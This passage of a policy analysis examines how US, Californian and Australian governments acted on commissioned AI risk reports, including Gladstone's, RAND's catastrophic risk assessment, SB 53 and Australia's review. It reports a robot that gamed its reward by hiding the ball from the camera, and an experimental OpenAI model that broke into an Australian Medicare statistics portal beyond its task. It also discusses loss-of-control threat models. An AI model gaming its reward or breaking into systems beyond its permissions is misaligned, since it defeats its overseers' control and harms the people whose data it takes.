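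In April 2025 the Harris brothers published a second major report, *America's Superintelligence Project*. It examined what the United States would need for a national effort to build AI far more capable than people. They warned that Chinese spies could penetrate American data centres and laboratories, that saboteurs could disable data centres cheaply, and that developers might be unable to control what they built. By their account, an unredacted version had circulated in the Trump White House. The new report focused more on protecting American AI from China than on limiting its development, so it better suited an administration that opposed licensing.

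### The recommendations in December 2026

Most of the plan's main proposals have not been adopted, and other organisations are still making similar ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum safety standards and could intervene in an emergency, subject to prompt court review. One frontier developer published its own framework in 2026, which includes private assessors and liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the company stated the liability rule only as a principle and left lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard.

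Some states have acted where Congress has not. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and California sets deadlines that depend on severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Both laws apply only to model developers, while Gladstone also wanted chip suppliers and data centre operators to be licensed.

| Recommendation | Who would own it | Position in December 2026 |
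|---|---|---|
| AI Observatory | An executive branch office that the summary does not name | No office has the whole job; CAISI and the NSA test some models |
| Mandatory interim safeguards | The executive branch | Review before release is voluntary; Commerce never finished its reporting rule |
| Interagency task force | Several agencies together | Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 but did not say what powers it had |
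| Controls on the chip supply chain | The executive branch | Controls began before Gladstone's contract; Trump rescinded Biden's broadest version |
| Emergency preparation | Interagency working groups | Strongest for cyberattacks; no agency has the job of stopping a model that its developer cannot stop |
| Safety research and standards | The executive branch | The 2025 action plan recommended a research programme under DARPA; NIST's guidance is voluntary |
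| Licensing agency (FAISA) | Congress would create it | Congress has not done so; a bill for a smaller office in Commerce lapsed |
| Legal limit on training compute | FAISA | No limit; Biden's threshold only triggered reports, and Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Ban on publishing powerful models' weights | Congress and FAISA | No ban; the 2025 action plan encourages open-weight models |
| Civil and criminal liability | Congress and the courts | Congress has not passed a liability law for frontier AI |
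| Treaty and International AI Agency | The State Department, with other governments | Neither exists; leading scientists called for a new international body in 2026 |

The interim measures have come closest to adoption, mostly in a weaker or voluntary form, because presidents could introduce them without Congress. The administration has moved in the opposite direction on open weights. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has promoted open models to other countries as a way to keep control of their data and adapt AI to their needs, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

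### Did the report influence policy?

The Harris brothers have suggested in a podcast interview that their work contributed to American export controls on AI chips. The commissioned report came too late to have influenced the first major controls, which the Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022, the same month as the State Department's tender and before Gladstone had a contract. In August 2022 the government had already told the chip designer Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China.

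The brothers' briefings, however, started in 2021 and may have helped some officials understand why large numbers of chips mattered. But the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021, and officials had long worried about China's military use of American technology. Officials would probably have written the controls without Gladstone. To show otherwise, the brothers would need an official to identify a part of the rules that came from their briefings.

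It is more plausible that Gladstone influenced later rules. Commerce tightened the controls in October 2023, while Gladstone was working on its plan, but largely to close loopholes in its own earlier rules. In January 2025, nearly a year after Gladstone delivered the plan, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which CNAS (2025) describes as proposing unprecedented rules on access to compute around the world. The framework also restricted exports of some model weights, which could suggest Gladstone's influence, but it exempted models whose weights developers had already published, and those were the models that worried Edouard Harris most. Trump rescinded the framework in 2025.

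Biden's executive order of October 2023 came four months before Gladstone's final report, although officials in Gladstone's workshops could have heard the report's ideas earlier. The order's reporting threshold was ten times the example limit in the report.

The best evidence that the report influenced Congress is the licensing framework that Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King released in April 2024, five weeks after the report became public. Its purpose was similar to the report's, and one of its options was a new agency. But Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licensing advanced AI in September 2023, so the idea was already circulating. The four senators also left out loss of control, which was half of Gladstone's subject, so if they drew on the report, they used only the part that other national security officials were already warning about.

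The creation of the Bureau of Emerging Threats is closest to the decision that the State Department paid Gladstone to inform. Rubio announced the bureau after the report, and the department had earlier told The Washington Times that it might refer to Gladstone's work. But officials had planned a bureau for cyber and emerging technologies, including AI, before Gladstone existed, and the new bureau's attention to foreign adversaries fits the Trump administration's general approach. The bureau might well have opened in much the same form without the department's tender.

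The most direct testimony to Gladstone's influence concerns its briefings. Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, said the firm was "instrumental" in teaching the department's leaders about advanced AI well before ChatGPT. He was speaking in Gladstone AI's own press release, so he was probably generous, and he did not link the briefings to a particular policy. If he was right, the firm changed how some senior officials thought about AI before the State Department had paid it for a report.

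## The catastrophic risk assessment that Congress required and RAND wrote

The State Department chose to hire Gladstone, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess the dangers that could set back or end human civilisation and report on them to Congress every ten years. The Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. RAND wrote the first assessment, which covered AI and five other hazards and described AI in much less alarming terms than Gladstone had.

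### What the Act requires

The Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. Its examples of such threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. The Act does not name AI, but the last example is broad enough to cover both weaponization and loss of control.

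The Secretary shares the work with the head of the department's disaster agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Both must coordinate the assessment with senior staff chosen by a long list of officials. These include the national security adviser, the heads of NASA and NIST, and the under secretary of state for arms control, whose part of the State Department had hired Gladstone a month earlier.

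The report must contain expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It must analyse the most worrying threats individually, forecast how the risk will change over ten years, and list all potential threats, including unlikely ones. The Secretary must explain what limits the assessment and how more research, money or legal authority could improve it.

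Congress required the Secretary to follow the assessment by adding an annex to each of the interagency operational plans that federal agencies use to coordinate their work in disasters. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume an extreme case in which much critical infrastructure is down, state and local governments can barely function, and the armed forces are fighting or otherwise unable to help much.

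| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report to four congressional committees on the risks | The Secretary, with FEMA | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Annex to each operational plan | The Secretary, with FEMA and the listed officials | None |
| National exercise to test the strategy | FEMA | One year after the annex |
| Recommendations to Congress on readiness and new powers | The Secretary, with FEMA and the listed officials | None |
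| Report on the strategy and the exercise | The Secretary, with FEMA | One year after the exercise |

Congress set no deadline for the annex, even though the deadline for the exercise depends on the annex and the deadline for the final report depends on the exercise. A department that never wrote the annex would therefore never miss the later deadlines.

According to the U.S. Code, the Act also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The Secretary can consult the Energy Department about AI, but the Act provides no power to compel another department or a developer to act.

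### The White House committee that Congress dropped

The original bill, which Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced in June 2022, would have put the president in charge. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) describes the version the committee approved that August. That version would have given the president 90 days to set up an interagency committee, led jointly by a presidential representative and a senior FEMA official. Its members would have included the Director of National Intelligence, whom the final law does not list.

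Under that version, the president would have reported to Congress. A second report, due within 180 days of the first, would have examined whether the government's plans to keep itself running were adequate for the risks identified. The assessment had to be unclassified, with an optional classified version, and the response strategy had to be public. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* supported the bill and argued that the interagency group should also keep the plans updated and tested.

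On 11 October 2022, the Congressional Record (2022) printed a version as an amendment to the defence bill, with the committee no longer in the table of contents. The final law also lacks the report on keeping the government running and the requirements to publish.

One advantage of giving the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security was that legislators would know which cabinet member to question about a late report. But the Secretary can only coordinate with the Defense and Energy departments, while the president can direct them. The Act requires the Secretary to assess the risks and answer for the assessment. A risk owner also needs money and the power to reduce the risks, and the Act provides neither. The Congressional Budget Office had not estimated what it would cost departments to carry out the original bill.

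### How the duty passed to RAND

Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA asked for help from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, the federally funded research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes the work as the foundation for meeting the Act's other requirements.

The work was late. RAND's email newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) was still calling the report new on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the statutory deadline. The team ran its literature searches on 11 September 2023, which left little more than three months before the deadline to review research on six hazards and write up the results.

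Passing the work to RAND also spread responsibility across more organisations. Congress had made the Secretary accountable, but the department's research directorate sponsored the study, RAND's staff made the judgements, and FEMA was supposed to use them. The report carries the usual notice that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's official views. It is also not the Secretary's report to Congress, since Willis and colleagues wrote only that their analyses would help inform FEMA's response to the Act. If a senator thought the AI chapter was complacent, the Secretary could say that RAND had written it, and RAND could say that it had no control over what the department did next.

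Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who writes about climate and disaster policy, thought the assessment's distance from government was a strength. In *Global Existential Risks*, he contrasted it with the US National Climate Assessment, which in his view political appointees and activist groups had heavily influenced. The RAND team did have some contact with government. It thanked several Homeland Security and FEMA officials for advice, along with Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who also worked for the department, though giving advice doesn't mean they controlled the conclusions.

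The conclusions also fit poorly with the accusation that RAND's donors were steering Washington's attention towards speculative AI catastrophes. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was one of the team's advisers, and the team still found the evidence for an AI takeover unconvincing.

### Six hazards and few probabilities

Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research, mostly from the decade to September 2023. For each hazard, they asked how it could lead to a catastrophe, what harm would follow, how good the evidence was and what could reduce the risk. They counted four types of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. Because the list goes beyond deaths, an AI system that left people alive but powerless could still count as catastrophic.

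| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Uncertain or increasing |
| Asteroids and comets | An object 3 km across about every 10 million years | Geological records and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
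| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker on tipping points | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, less clear when, where and with what global effects | Constant |

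For the natural hazards, these figures are enough to answer Congress's question about the next 30 years. If an event has a constant annual probability *p*, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. For a supereruption, *p* is about 0.000067, so the chance is one in 500. For a 3-kilometre asteroid, it is about three in a million. The same calculation doesn't work for AI, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate *p*, and *p* would change whenever companies built more capable systems.

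Congress had asked for an estimate of the total risk. The Secretary could omit an estimate for an individual threat if it was not "reasonably feasible and credible", but this exception did not cover the total. Willis and colleagues did not list the total among their tasks, and they covered six hazards, not every potential threat. The Secretary could have used the department's own report to fill these gaps.

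The RAND team defended its approach by saying that it would have had little confidence in any probability for a new or poorly understood hazard, even if it came from a careful survey of experts. It also thought that comparing such different hazards mainly by probability would hide more information than it revealed. These are better reasons than agencies had for leaving likelihood out of their infrastructure assessments, where most had followed a faulty template.

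But the team was not entirely consistent. Its summary gives a range of estimates for nuclear war, which also depends on human decisions, but no numbers for AI, although the AI chapter reports some. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Such figures are only opinions, but a wide range in the summary would have shown legislators how unsure the experts were.

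### How the assessment treated AI

Willis and colleagues saw AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers. Unlike an asteroid or a bomb, which does physical damage by itself, AI does harm through the people and systems that use it. In the two general pathways they described, someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe, or AI could influence a critical system in ways that conflict with human goals.

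RAND attributed the second danger to faults in how developers build and train AI. In a specification failure, the system pursues a goal that only approximates what people want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot to grasp a ball and rewarded it when a human observer thought it had succeeded. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it had grasped the ball. In a robustness failure, a system works well in training but malfunctions when it encounters something unfamiliar. Attackers can also tamper with a system's data, and operators may be unable to see why it has gone wrong or to correct it after release.

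The chapter then follows these faults into particular catastrophes:

- **Nuclear war.** A system that advises commanders could wrongly report an incoming attack, and a leader might order retaliation. The team thought this much likelier than an AI system launching weapons without any human intending it.
- **Pandemics.** AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. In a related experiment, researchers changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity and it proposed new chemical weapons, but making such molecules remained a separate obstacle.
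- **Environmental damage.** An AI system told to maximise farm output might speed up deforestation if nobody had included the value of forests in its goal.
- **Economic and social disruption.** Faulty AI could damage markets or power grids faster than people could intervene. In 2012 a fault in ordinary trading software cost one firm $440 million in a day.
- **Human disempowerment.** A highly capable system might take power and resources from people, who could be unable to understand or resist it.

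The team was most sceptical about disempowerment, which is closest to what Gladstone meant by loss of control. It found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years and described such scenarios as philosophical thought exercises. It called the likelihood over a century unknowable.

In 2024 the US government received two commissioned reports, one that treated loss of control as urgent and one that found little evidence for it. Their methods explain part of the difference. Gladstone interviewed people at the leading laboratories and elsewhere, and reported unpublished worries. RAND reviewed published research, which is easier to check but slower to reflect what developers are seeing. Neither method could establish how likely a loss of control was.

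RAND's wording is easy to misread, because a lack of compelling evidence for a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. Willis and colleagues warned in a footnote that low confidence does not mean low probability, but an official who read only the AI chapter could miss it. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 have since provided some evidence of systems acting outside their developers' control. They were far from a global catastrophe, but they make the phrase "thought exercises" seem too dismissive.

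The assessment is also unclear about how AI risk will change over the next decade. Its discussion of trends says the change is too uncertain to determine with any confidence, but the accompanying table marks the risk as increasing. The AI chapter says in one place that the risks will continue to grow and in another that they might. The team probably expected the risk to grow but could not say by how much.

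### What RAND recommended, and what it left out for AI

The five recommendations are general. Willis and colleagues wanted governments to:

1. use comprehensive risk assessments when managing catastrophic risks;
2. fund a coordinated research programme to reduce uncertainty and find better ways to manage the risks;
3. write plans for hazards where the evidence is good enough;
4. expand international cooperation;
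5. adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove.

For AI, planners would therefore rely on research, imagined scenarios and exercises until the evidence improved. The report also lists possible safeguards, including human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist. The pause is not among the report's five recommendations. Unlike Gladstone, RAND did not propose a regulator or say which department should carry out each measure.

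The most important omission for FEMA is response and recovery, which the team judged "not applicable" to AI because the possible routes to catastrophe were so uncertain. FEMA's main job is to help people during and after disasters, so the omission left it with little to do about AI.

That judgement seems too strong. Nobody can write a detailed plan for every AI failure, but people without electricity or clean water need much the same help whether a hurricane, a hacker or an AI agent cut off the supply. The annex that Congress required is about those needs, whatever the cause. Willis and colleagues themselves noted that civil defence and a more resilient society would help with many of the hazards. FEMA could have planned for the consequences of an AI catastrophe without first deciding how likely one was.

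Pielke mostly praised the report, calling it well done, and focused on its treatment of climate change. He said it did not identify climate change as an existential risk. That is correct if "existential" means extinction, but the report also warned of potentially catastrophic outcomes if warming exceeded 4°C and projected that climate risk would increase. More broadly, he worried that governments pay too much attention to familiar dangers and too little to unfamiliar ones.

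He also wanted the assessment to cover more hazards and be updated every year or two. The case for frequent updates is strongest for AI, which is changing much faster than hazards such as supervolcanoes. RAND's searches ended six months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the next report isn't due until 2033. The Act requires an update at least every ten years, so Homeland Security could commission one sooner without a new law.

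### What happened to the later duties

It is harder to tell how far Homeland Security and FEMA have gone beyond the assessment. The final law does not require them to publish the annexes, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the annexes exist or whether the one-year deadline for the exercise has started.

FEMA has continued to run large national exercises, which an older law requires at least every two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), the 2024 exercise simulated a hurricane in Hawaii, complicated by cyberattacks in Guam. The 2026 exercise, which began in April and will finish in 2027, simulates damage to critical infrastructure from cyberattacks made possible by a terrorist organisation.

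The 2026 scenario overlaps with the Act's assumptions about broken infrastructure, and its lessons could be useful after an AI-assisted attack. But the Act calls for an exercise that tests a particular strategy when state governments may barely function and the military can offer little help. The Congressional Research Service does not connect either exercise to the Act. It says the 2026 exercise is meant to test preparedness for national security risks and support the administration's priorities.

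The National Security Council's committee of senior officials often sets the priorities behind these exercises, and FEMA does not directly choose their subject. The Act therefore made FEMA responsible for leading an exercise whose subject the White House may influence. FEMA does not release reports on the results. In 2020 GAO found that FEMA lacked a formal way to track the lessons and corrections from its exercises. Homeland Security agreed and set up systems to track them.

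FEMA's future was uncertain for much of this period. In his first week back in office, Trump called for the agency to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). He also set up a council to review FEMA. The council wanted its recommendations phased in over two to three years, the Congressional Research Service reported, and many would probably need legislation. FEMA had meanwhile reported staff losses, insufficient disaster funds and operational strain. In February 2025 GAO added the delivery of federal disaster assistance to its list of high-risk government programmes.

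A presidential review cannot cancel a duty that Congress has written into law, but it can affect what gets done, because managers facing staff shortages and a possible reorganisation are likely to put hurricanes and floods ahead of an annex with no deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* raises the more basic question of whether FEMA will keep the capacity to coordinate the federal response to major incidents.

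### Does a statute work better than a contract?

The Act has some advantages over the State Department's contract with Gladstone. It names the people who must report and the committees they must report to, and it requires them to report again. If the Secretary of Homeland Security misses a deadline, any of the four committees can ask why. The State Department had no public duty to respond to Gladstone or to commission another study when the first became outdated.

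A statute can also outlast a change of president. Willis and colleagues cited Biden's 2023 executive order, one of the main policies described in this first assessment, as a step towards safer AI. Trump revoked the order less than three months after RAND's newsletter announced their report. He could not revoke the Act in the same way, and the duty to assess catastrophic risk survived.

But Homeland Security had to produce its assessment whether or not anyone there wanted to act on it, whereas the State Department bureau chose to hire Gladstone. The Act also does not require the Secretary to accept or reject RAND's recommendations. A discretionary contract may therefore reach a more interested official, though a statute is better at ensuring that the assessment is repeated.

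The older exercise law sets a fixed interval, and FEMA has held national exercises under both Trump and Biden since 2018, though it cancelled most of the 2020 exercise because of Covid-19. But the Act sets dates only for the first report and its successors. To get a similar result for planning, Congress could set a date for the annex and require FEMA to publish an unclassified version and the Secretary to reply in writing to each recommendation.

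Even those changes would mainly improve the government's response to a catastrophe, and would not let Homeland Security stop a developer from causing one. When Congress wanted aircraft manufacturers to manage safety better, it gave the FAA a deadline to issue a binding rule, which the FAA already had the power to enforce. Homeland Security has no similar power over AI developers, so even a timely, well-written assessment could leave it unable to order any of them to act.

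## What governments did with four other reports

Gladstone and RAND wrote for departments that had no power over AI developers. Congress, the governor of California and the Australian prime minister had much more power to act on the reports they asked for, and some official action followed in each case. The International AI Safety Report went to about thirty governments, and its effects are the hardest to trace.

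### A commission that drafted its own legislation

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence bill of August 2018. Leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, the Secretary of Defense chose two and the Secretary of Commerce chose one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Jason Matheny, who later became RAND's president, was also a member.

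During 2020, before finishing their final report, the commissioners sent Congress several batches of recommendations. Legislators received them early enough to add them to that year's defence bill, which Congress passes every year even when it passes little else. The final report, published in March 2021, ran to more than 750 pages and came with draft legislative language, so a congressional aide who liked a proposal could start from text already written as law.

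The results were mixed:

| What the commission wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A national research resource to give academics computing power and data | Congress set up a task force in January 2021, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 |
| A higher place in the Pentagon's hierarchy for its joint AI centre | Congress made the centre report to the deputy secretary |
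| Public money for American chip factories | Congress authorised a programme in January 2021 and funded it in August 2022 |
| A White House technology council led by the vice president | President Biden did not create one |
| A digital service academy to train technologists for government | Congress did not create one |
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | Federal spending stayed far below this |

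Congress mostly accepted changes that cost little and fitted into a defence bill. The main exception was the chip funding, which already had strong supporters. Legislators had introduced a bill to subsidise chip factories in June 2020, and universities had campaigned for the research resource. The share of recommendations that became law is a poor measure of this record because it gives an order to set up a task force the same weight as a tenfold increase in research spending, and Congress was much readier to do the first. It is also unclear how to score a law that adopts half of an idea.

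The link between the commission and the smaller provisions is fairly well documented, because readers can compare the commission's recommendations with the law. The evidence that it influenced export controls is weaker.

This commission had more influence than Tama's findings would have predicted, given that it met none of his three conditions. This may be because the legislators who chose most of its members sat on the committees that would receive its drafts. They had a stake in its success, and they controlled the bill its drafts were meant for.

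Critics objected to the members' commercial interests. Besides Schmidt, the commission included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Their companies sold computing to the government or wanted to, and the commission advised the government to buy and fund much more AI. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he was chair without publicly disclosing it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had to sue before a federal judge ruled that the commission must open its meetings and records to the public.

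Few people outside these companies had run large AI projects, so Congress had good reason to want some of them as members. That is a weaker reason for making one of them chair, or for keeping his investments private. The members' interests may also have affected which subjects the report emphasized. It is largely about how America could compete with China, with much less on how the government might restrain an American developer whose model was dangerous.

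When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, run by the commission's former executive director. This left a staff to promote the commission's recommendations, which most commissions don't have after they close. But it also meant that Schmidt, who had business interests in the field, was paying for the follow-up to a public body's work.

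### California's second attempt

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Newsom said that it singled out models by size and cost, and that a small specialised model could be just as dangerous. The same day, he announced that he had asked several experts to help California find a better approach.

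Three of them led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and founded an AI company, so Wiener's supporters had some reason to expect a report that would set the subject aside.

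The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version on 17 June. It drew on the history of tobacco, energy and the early internet, where companies had sometimes known about dangers long before the public did. The group used these cases to argue that developers should disclose more about their models and that outsiders should be able to check those disclosures. It neither endorsed nor opposed a particular bill.

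Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster. About three weeks after the report came out, he added requirements to publish safety information and report incidents. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Subject | The report of June 2025 | SB 53 | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
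| Safety practices | Developers should tell the public more about safety and security | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Close |
| Information on each model | Disclose testing, the sources of training data and effects after release | Developers must publish a report with each new model; large ones must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Partial, because it omits training data |
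| Outside checks | Encourage independent evaluation and protect researchers who do it from legal threats | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators | Weak |
| Incidents | Create a system for reporting harmful events | Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Close |
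| Whistleblowers | Protect people who report dangers, and consider including contractors | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks; large developers need an anonymous channel | Partial |
| Who must comply | Combine several measures, update them, and be wary of limits based on a developer's size | Applies above 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year; a state department proposes updates | Partial |
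| Penalties | Leaves the amounts to legislators | Up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general must seek in court | Beyond the report |
| Public computing | Not a main subject | A consortium plans the cluster, called CalCompute | Separate origin |

The link between the report and the law is unusually well documented. SB 53's opening findings name the working group and credit it with recommending sound principles. The timing also fits, since Wiener added the transparency requirements just after the final report came out.

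Those duties were already in SB 1047, which included a published safety protocol, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The group's main contribution was probably to help legislators and the governor agree on which parts of the old bill to keep. They dropped the mandatory audits and the shutdown requirement. In Boswell's terms, the report substantiated a policy that already had a sponsor. The governor could hardly dismiss it, because he had chosen the experts who wrote it.

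SB 53 matches the group's report least closely on outside checks, even though verification was central to the group's argument. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. A developer can now satisfy the law by stating that no outsider evaluated its model.

SB 53 gives named offices some responsibility for both kinds of AI risk, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons as well as a model that evades its developer's control. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and the attorney general can sue over breaches. Neither can stop a developer from releasing a model, and the state has not assigned that job to any other office.

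### Australia's review of its own response

The Australian case began with a real incident. An experimental OpenAI model, running inside the company without the full safeguards of its public products, was assigned to research spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into another agency's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

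Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

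OpenAI's delay was far longer, but the nine days are more relevant to how government divides responsibility. Services Australia treated the email as a report of a faulty website, which it appeared to be. The people whose job was to look for security holes had no clear duty to notice that an AI system had escaped its developer's control.

#### Who wrote the review

The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), dated 24 September, assigned the review to PM&C itself. The department was to work with the Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. Officials wrote the review, so it is not a commissioned report in the usual sense. Two of the agencies involved had handled OpenAI's notification, so they were helping to judge their own conduct.

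PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government's procedures were well designed for dealing with malicious hackers but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Because agencies were unsure whether the incident was new, nobody considered its wider implications early on. The review also called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but described the company as constructive afterwards.

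The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the report more favourably. He said it made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections" and agencies among the best in the world, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The public could not check his account against the text at the time, because on 10 November the government had published only the 18 recommendations. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that it was withholding the rest for national security reasons. The review is now on PM&C's website, including its findings about the government's own procedures.

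#### What the 18 recommendations require

The government accepted all 18 recommendations and said it had begun to carry them out. However, accepting a recommendation to consider a measure does not commit a government to adopting it. The table lists the main recommendations and the body that must act on each.

| Recommendation | Who must act | What acceptance commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange more information with frontier developers | The government as a whole | Strengthen the arrangements, engage with OpenAI's Australian taskforce and explore staff exchanges |
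| Attract developers' research and safety work to Australia | The government as a whole | Continue to encourage it |
| Mandatory AI safety reports with a time limit | The government as a whole | Consider it |
| Protection for companies that report incidents and near misses | The government as a whole | Explore options |
| Criminal law reform | The Attorney-General's Department, consulting the federal police, Home Affairs and others | Consider options |
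| Capacity for research and model evaluation | The AI Safety Institute | Consider what it needs |
| National crisis plans | The agencies responsible for each plan | Consider how AI affects each hazard, then report findings and proposed changes by the end of 2026 |
| Cyber defence | Government agencies | Train staff in AI, strengthen basic defences and put fewer systems on the internet |

Most steps that would affect developers are therefore still options. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date for a reporting rule. Agencies have firmer instructions about their own computers, which the government already controls.

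The recommendation on crisis plans is more promising than it looks. Australia, like Britain, assigns each kind of emergency to an agency, and the review says that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many of them. Agencies must now reconsider their plans by a set date. FEMA could have done something similar after RAND's assessment. No agency is clearly responsible for loss of control, however, unless one decides to add it to an existing plan.

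One option for criminal law is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company developed a model that behaved harmfully and had not taken reasonable steps to stop it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that quotes the recommendations. The offence would fill a gap in the law, since nobody at OpenAI had told the model to break into anything. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke compared that excuse to a claim that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

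That proposal is in tension with the one on reporting. Officials want companies to disclose near misses early, and they suggest copying existing rules that limit how the government can use what companies tell it about cyberattacks. But a company that fears prosecution will consult its lawyers before reporting anything, which could delay disclosure. The two proposals can coexist if the law limits how the government uses a report but still allows prosecution for the conduct it describes, though much will depend on the details.

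#### Whether the review caused what followed

When Albanese released the recommendations, he also announced a new AI safety regulator. It would be able to impose large penalties on companies that broke mandatory safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that companies "will have to" follow the safeguards. On reporting, the government went further than its officials' review, which had asked it only to consider a compulsory system.

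It is hard to credit the review for the regulator. The government was already working on national AI standards when it ordered the review, which was meant to inform them under its terms of reference. The break-in was also a strong reason to act, and ministers would have faced pressure for new rules even without PM&C's review.

At least one related decision came before the review. In late September, the government ordered departments to urgently assess the security of outdated systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported. iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months* identifies Home Affairs as the department that gave the order. This work had already started when the review said that the government should reduce its reliance on old technology.

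Information Age expects legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported on 20 November that the government had set neither a timetable nor the size of the penalties, and planned more consultation before drafting a bill. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing and how the public would know the testers were competent. The question is fair because the institute has only been told to consider what capacity it needs.

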